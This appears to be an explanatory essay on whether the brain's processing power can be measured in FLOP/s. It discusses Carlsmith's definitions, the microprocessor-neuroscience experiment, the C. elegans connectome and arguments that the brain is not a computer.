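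Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by computing power. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Models have progressed unevenly across these abilities. They hold fluent conversations, which he placed near the top, and prove theorems that no mathematician could, but they do not match a competent research assistant. If progress were even, a machine with brain-level hardware would match people at everything at about the same time. Models can also write at speaking speed using far less arithmetic than the middle estimate for the brain.

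No single amount of hardware marks the point where machines become as capable as people, because the amount differs from one ability to another, training and running a system require separate amounts of computing, and better methods lower both. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can suggest how much computing is enough for a very good learning method, but not when anyone will find that method.

Moravec's weaker claim, that computing power sets the pace of research, is harder to dismiss. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains, but he also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. So cheaper hardware may speed up AI mostly by letting people, and increasingly AI systems, try more ideas. The size of this effect depends on the formula Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998.

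## Whether an operation count is a valid measure of a brain

A person takes about 500 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper, a rate of 0.002 multiplications per second. A computer that imitates that person's brain may need 10^15 FLOP/s, so it would perform 5 × 10^17 FLOPs in those 500 seconds to get the same product. A computer that multiplies the numbers directly needs one 64-bit FLOP, if the first 15 digits or so of the answer are enough.

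Both figures for the person can be right because they count different things. The low figure counts finished multiplications, while the high one counts the arithmetic in a model of the whole brain, which has to see the page, guide the pencil, recall the multiplication table and do everything else a brain does. Language models have the same gap. Kimi K2.6 uses about 10^11 FLOPs for each token it writes, and a twenty-digit product takes roughly ten tokens, so one multiplication takes about 10^12 FLOPs. The chips perform all of those operations, but a speed estimate based only on finished multiplications would be about a trillion times too low.

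The low figure depends on the task and the high figure depends on the neuron model, so neither is the brain's speed. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, and a program of similar accuracy takes about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, which gives an estimate of 10^10 FLOP/s for the same brain. Simulating every neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations instead of Izhikevich's two would take about a hundred times as many operations for the neurons, even though the brain is the same.

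### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

Carlsmith concludes that people who speak of the brain's FLOP/s probably don't share a clear definition, and that they slip between several different ideas. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no answer until the asker explains what the number is for. The number could be the fewest bricks that would carry the same traffic, the bricks in a copy of the steel design, the bricks a local builder would use, or the bricks that weigh as much as the steel. Carlsmith finds four similar meanings for the brain's FLOP/s.

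One possible measure is the fewest FLOP/s that could do everything the brain does, by any method. This is a definite number, but studying the brain can only give an upper bound on it. How far the minimum is below that bound depends on the best possible algorithms, which nobody knows. Christiano expects that the brain performs at least some tasks almost as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources on them. If he is right, the minimum is close to what the brain uses, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

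Another meaning adds the condition that the program must work in a brain-like way, but it is hard to decide how brain-like it must be. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, and then compute everything inside each half by the most efficient method available. Requiring neuron-like units, realistic wiring and realistic firing rates, but not ion channels, would settle the number, but the choice of requirements would be arbitrary.

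Asking for "the brain's own algorithm" does not help, because even a simple chip has no single one. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, playing the video game Donkey Kong. The same chip running the same game can be given three different operation counts. It ran at about a million cycles per second and needed at least two cycles per instruction, so it carried out at most 500,000 instructions per second. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses a simulation of the chip with 3,510 transistors, and counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 3.5 billion operations per second. The chip has no floating-point circuits, so each FLOP takes many instructions, which gives perhaps a thousand FLOP/s.

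Nick Beckstead suggested a stricter condition to Carlsmith. Every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and every step of the program to a change between those brain states. This rules out the shortcut of computing each hemisphere's work in a way unlike the brain's. It leaves open how exact the match must be and which steps are basic enough to be exempt. Carlsmith thinks a condition like this might work.

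The figure could also mean the FLOP/s of a system that somebody could actually find or build. This could be the first such system that people build, one produced by a training procedure like today's, or one found by a search like evolution. For forecasting AI, Carlsmith prefers the FLOP/s that the earliest human-built systems will use. But estimating this requires predicting which research will succeed and how much data and training it will take. The answer would also change with the date, since methods improve.

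An operation count can also be treated as the brain's speed, like the rated speed of a computer. That number depends on what counts as an operation. Synaptic events could count, but so could the opening and closing of ion channels, which happens far more often. Counting FLOPs is no clearer. A synapse that raises a neuron's voltage arguably does an addition, but other processes match no single arithmetic step, so the estimator has to model them and decide how closely the model must resemble the brain.

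Carlsmith thinks a more promising approach is to ask for the most demanding useful task that an ideal programmer could make the machine do. For NVIDIA's V100 chip, the answer would be a task that uses its rated 10^14 FLOP/s, because no programmer could get more out of it. For a brain, the answer depends on what counts as programming. If it means only teaching through speech and reading, the brain's own ways of learning limit the result, but if it includes adjusting synapses directly, the programmer might end up building a different device.

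### Why a sufficient budget survives the objection

The claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough means only that some program running at that speed could do what the brain does. One adequate model, at any level of detail, would prove it. If a second model did the same job with 10^14 FLOP/s, the claim would still be true, though 10^15 would be more than necessary. Disagreement about what counts as brain-like therefore doesn't undermine the claim.

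A conversion rate such as "one brain equals 10^15 FLOP/s" would be valid only if every adequate model of the brain gave the same number. Two such models could differ a hundredfold, and nothing in the brain would determine which count to use. The rate would also have to work in reverse, but nobody can use a brain to perform 10^15 floating-point operations per second. If all eight billion people multiplied ten-digit numbers on paper, they would complete 16 million multiplications per second, about a two-millionth of the 64-bit peak of one Rubin chip.

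Sharma measures the world's computing power in brains but treats the unit as a rough measure, and writes that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". A data centre rated at a million brains has a million times the FLOP/s chosen to represent one brain, which is no reason to think it could do the work of a million people.

Carlsmith's sufficient budget applies to tasks, which he defines as turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. He assumes that an ordinary, non-quantum computer can do such tasks if it is fast enough, and that human brains are alike enough for one budget to cover any task that any person can do. The budget does not have to be enough for one machine to match the best physicist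 and the best musician at the same time.

### Differences between brains and computers

Critics of the comparison often list ways brains differ from computers. Carlsmith replies that his estimates do not assume the two are similar. But some of these differences change the estimates, and others limit what they apply to.

The brain's lack of a central clock changes the estimated operation count but doesn't prevent a comparison with computers. A chip's clock sets when its circuits take each step, whereas each neuron fires whenever its own voltage crosses the threshold. A simulation of the brain divides time into steps, which makes spike timing less precise. With one-millisecond steps, two spikes that arrive 0.3 milliseconds apart can count as simultaneous. If that matters, shorter steps fix it but require more computation. Running Izhikevich's model for every neuron takes about 10^15 FLOP/s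 with one-millisecond steps and about 10^16 FLOP/s with steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

The brain's signals are also partly analogue, meaning they vary smoothly instead of jumping between fixed values. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (The New York Times, 2015) that researchers still did not know whether the brain is analogue, digital or a mix. A digital computer can only approximate a smooth quantity, but noise limits how precise the approximation needs to be. If noise blurs a voltage by 1% of its range, only about a hundred levels can be told apart, and seven bits are enough to represent them.

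Analogue signals could raise the count in two ways. A neuron's membrane adds up thousands of currents at once because charge accumulates, whereas a computer needs a separate addition for each. The synapse formula already includes those additions, but it leaves out other analogue signals. In some neurons, including cells in early sensory systems and many in invertebrates, neurotransmitter release follows the voltage continuously instead of depending on spikes. In others, the shape of a spike or the voltage just before it can alter the release. Many of these effects need a tenth of a second or more of sustained stimulation, and most of the studies Carlsmith looked at show that they can occur in a dish, not that thought relies on them. He did not feel well informed on this point and left them out mainly because the field does not treat them as central.

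Synapses both store a weight and apply it, whereas most computers keep memory apart from arithmetic. This affects which machines can perform the required FLOPs, but not how many are required. At one byte for each of 10^15 synaptic events per second, a computer would have to move a petabyte every second, the full memory bandwidth of roughly 50 Rubin chips. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights in his large simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

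Neurons behave partly at random, so no computer could predict exactly what a particular brain will do next. But the same brain would not repeat itself exactly either, and it still does its tasks. A model therefore only has to stay within the brain's own variation, which probably lowers the precision it needs. If the randomness itself is useful, the model has to imitate it. Drawing a random number takes around ten simple operations, so drawing one for every synaptic event would roughly double an estimate of 10 FLOP per event.

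The brain also keeps changing its own structure. Synapses form, disappear, strengthen and weaken, and neurons adjust how strongly they respond to input. A chip's circuits are fixed, but a simulation can store the brain's wiring as data and update it. This takes extra arithmetic for learning and much more memory, but it is possible in principle.

Dependence on a body is harder to convert into FLOP/s. The person doing the multiplication used paper as memory, so 0.002 FLOP/s is the rate of the person, pencil and paper together. Similarly, the springiness and weight of legs do part of the work of walking. Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of such tasks, which is reasonable if it can be separated from the body's share. A computer without a body may need extra FLOP/s to make up for what the body does, or it may fail at tasks that require a body. For those tasks, the comparison has to be between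 a person and a robot.

### The claim that the brain is not a computer

A more radical objection is that the brain does not compute, so the comparison makes no sense. The psychologist Robert Epstein argued in *The empty brain* (2016) that the brain does not process information or store memories, and that nobody will ever find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in it. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Brains Are Not Computers*, he contrasts people with computers, which store the word "dog" as three bytes, one for each letter.

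Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) replied that genomes, immune systems and brains all seem to process information. Epstein is right that a brain has no file containing the symphony, but a neural network that can recite a poem has no file containing the poem either, because what it learned is spread over its weights. A pianist who plays the symphony from memory must also have changed physically while learning it, in a way that now determines which notes come next. The argument hardly matters for the operation count, because the synapse formula counts arriving spikes and doesn't depend on whether the brain stores files.

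Marcus argued that emotions do not set brains apart from computers, as some people think. He pointed out that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, works in roughly the same way as the rest of the brain. It transmits signals, integrates information and turns inputs into outputs, which is roughly what computers do.

Much of the dispute is about the word "computer". In 2022 the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued that people were disagreeing because they used the word in different senses. If it means a human-made machine that follows instructions one after another, the brain is clearly not a computer. Computer scientists use the word more broadly for a physical system that could in principle compute anything computable. The brain meets that definition, since a person with enough paper and time could work through any program by hand.

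In *Brains as Computers*, Romain Brette (2022) objects that the broad definition includes too much. A large enough pile of electronic parts "could in principle" compute anything if somebody assembled it, but nobody would call the pile a computer. Brette thinks a computer has to be programmable, which requires a fixed machine, a changeable program and somebody to change it. The brain surgeon Wilder Penfield could call the brain a literal computer because he believed that a separate mind programs it. Brette sees no programmer without such a mind. A cat's brain adapts to experience, but the cat cannot program itself to play chess. Nobody can cleanly divide a brain into hardware and software either, because a living thing continually rebuilds all of its parts.

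Brette also separates algorithms from laws. An algorithm is a finite series of elementary steps. The planets obey laws without carrying out steps, and so does the membrane that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe, even though a computer can solve those equations step by step. In earlier work he criticised the idea of a neural code, in which one part of the brain encodes, say, the position of a sound for another part to decode. Experimenters can read the supposed code because they know where the sound came from, but the rest of the brain does not have that information.

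If Brette is right, the brain performs no operations, so asking how many it performs is a mistake. Estimates in bits per spike, such as the 13 bits that Martins and colleagues credit to each synaptic event, would also lose much of their meaning. The sufficient budget would keep its meaning, because it requires only that a computer can calculate what the brain's laws lead to, just as astronomers can accurately calculate the positions of planets that do no calculating themselves. Brette accepts that an algorithm can simulate the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

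An older argument, from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, bears on whether any computer could do the brain's tasks. From the 1970s, he argued that everyday competence rests on bodily skill and a feel for the situation, which nobody can write out as rules. He was criticizing programs made of explicit rules, but neural networks now learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. The part of his argument that still applies concerns software and bodies more than operations per second.

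The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians' thinking cannot follow formal rules, and if he were right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain. He relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose said mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, and he looked for the explanation in unknown physics acting on microtubules inside neurons. The usual reply is that mathematicians know the statement is true only if they know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could establish this for rules as complicated as a whole brain's. Tegmark also calculated in 1999 that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about 10^-13 seconds, ten billion times faster than a neuron fires.

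A weaker version of the idea, in which the brain works like an ordinary quantum computer, would change the operation count but still allow a comparison. A conventional computer can simulate a quantum one, though the number of operations needed can grow exponentially with the size of the quantum computer. Carlsmith leaves quantum effects out of his estimates.

### Recent arguments about consciousness

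Most of the contributions from 2025 and 2026 concern whether a computer could have experiences. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that a computation is someone's description of a physical process, as a map is a description of a landscape. In their view, a simulated brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. They think consciousness depends on the physical organisation of living metabolism, although they do not rule out a conscious artificial system with the right kind of physics.

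Bishop and Nasuto also respond to mechanistic computationalism, the view that computation is a real feature of a physical mechanism, fixed by what its parts do. They reply that somebody still has to choose which physical states to treat as the same, where the system ends and how to interpret its states. Their point applies to counting operations too, as the three different counts for the MOS 6502 show. For a chip, the designers' documents settle which count people normally use, but no such documents exist for the brain.

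Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what signals mean. He argues that the voltages in a chip represent something only to someone who knows how to decode them, and that this knowledge lies outside the chip. Because conscious experience contains meaningful information about the world, he concludes that the brain must do something besides compute.

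*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues against such objections that if consciousness depends on how a system's internal causes are organised, a simulation that truly has that organisation also has any consciousness that comes with it. A critic would have to name what the simulation lacks, whether biological, electromagnetic or quantum, and explain why it is necessary. The paper does not claim that consciousness depends on computation or that ordinary digital computers already have the right organisation.

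These arguments do not change Carlsmith's FLOP/s budget, because his definition of matching the brain does not require consciousness. Simulating a multiplication still gives the product, even though simulating a storm makes nothing wet. The arguments would matter to anyone who divides the world's computing power by a FLOP/s figure to forecast how many conscious minds it could support.

*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) uses arithmetic to argue that the brain cannot be a classical digital computer. It assumes that two experiences a person can tell apart must correspond to two different brain states. It then calculates how much information it takes to distinguish the experiences of a lifetime and compares that with estimates of the brain's capacity.

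The result depends a lot on how much of each experience the brain has to keep. The cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, which is about 500 petabytes over 80 years. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores between 0.1 and 1 petabyte, so it could not keep all of this. But at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for behaviour, a lifetime takes only about 3 gigabytes. People forget most of what they see, so an account that requires the brain to keep nearly all of it is hard to accept.

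### Using neuroscience on a microprocessor

Some critics argue that because neuroscientists do not understand how the brain works, nobody can know how much computing would replace it. Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. Other researchers had already made a perfect wiring diagram by photographing the chip and tracing every connection. A simulation of the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall recorded the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

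Jonas and Kording then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. They disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damage to one area. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that the affected games happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

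Other standard methods gave similarly misleading results. The switching of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of them directly controlled it. Averaging the activity over patches of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products. A statistical test for influence between parts of the chip found some real connections and missed others. A method that reduces the activity to six patterns picked out the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. Even so, none of the methods produced the understanding of a processor that an engineering student has.

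Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A processor has one type of transistor with three terminals, whereas a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, each typically with thousands of inputs. Brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip, and the three games used only a little of what the chip can do.

Among methods of estimating processing power, the experiment most undermines the functional method. To scale up from a program, a researcher has to know what share of the brain does the same job as the program, and the usual evidence for this comes from brain damage, recordings and scans. If someone used such evidence to find the share of the chip that plays Donkey Kong and scaled up from that, the result would be meaningless.

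The mechanistic method holds up better. The simulated chip ran the games because it had the right wiring and the right rule for each transistor, and nobody had to understand the games to build it. A brain model could succeed in the same way if neuroscientists knew the rule for each neuron, which they don't. But copying every part made the simulator too slow for anyone to play a game on it for long, whereas programs that imitate the chip's instructions instead of its transistors run the same games easily on an ordinary computer. Copying parts can therefore show that a given amount of computation is enough for a task, but that amount may be far more than the task needs.

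### The worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *C. elegans* is the standard example of how little a wiring diagram reveals. Biologists spent more than a dozen years tracing the roughly 7,000 connections among its 302 neurons and published the map in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like a real worm across a wide range of situations, and later models still reproduce only some of the worm's behaviours.

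The failure comes from a lack of data, not of computing power. The map shows which neurons connect but not how strong most connections are or how each cell responds to its inputs. Even if each neuron needed the 10^13 FLOP/s of Hay's compartmental model, the whole worm would need 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than the 16-bit peak of one Rubin chip.

The worm is also a poor stand-in for a human brain. Most of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so the synapse formula, which counts spikes, does not describe it well. Success or failure in modeling the worm therefore cannot settle whether the formula works for people.

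Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project, argues that researchers with a faithful simulation of the worm could learn how much detail a nervous system needs by simplifying the simulation step by step until the behaviour broke down. No such simulation exists yet, so the evidence from the worm is compatible with anything from the 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron of Izhikevich's equations to the 10^13 of Hay's model, a difference of nearly a billion times. The lack of a test keeps the estimates for people wide but gives no reason to raise or lower them.

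How to treat that range depends on the purpose. Carlsmith distinguishes between how scientists should study the brain and how someone should forecast now what they will find. A researcher building a worm model has good reason to keep every detail until an experiment shows that it can be left out. A forecaster who applied the same standard would always reach the highest estimate, because almost no detail of the brain has been proved unnecessary.
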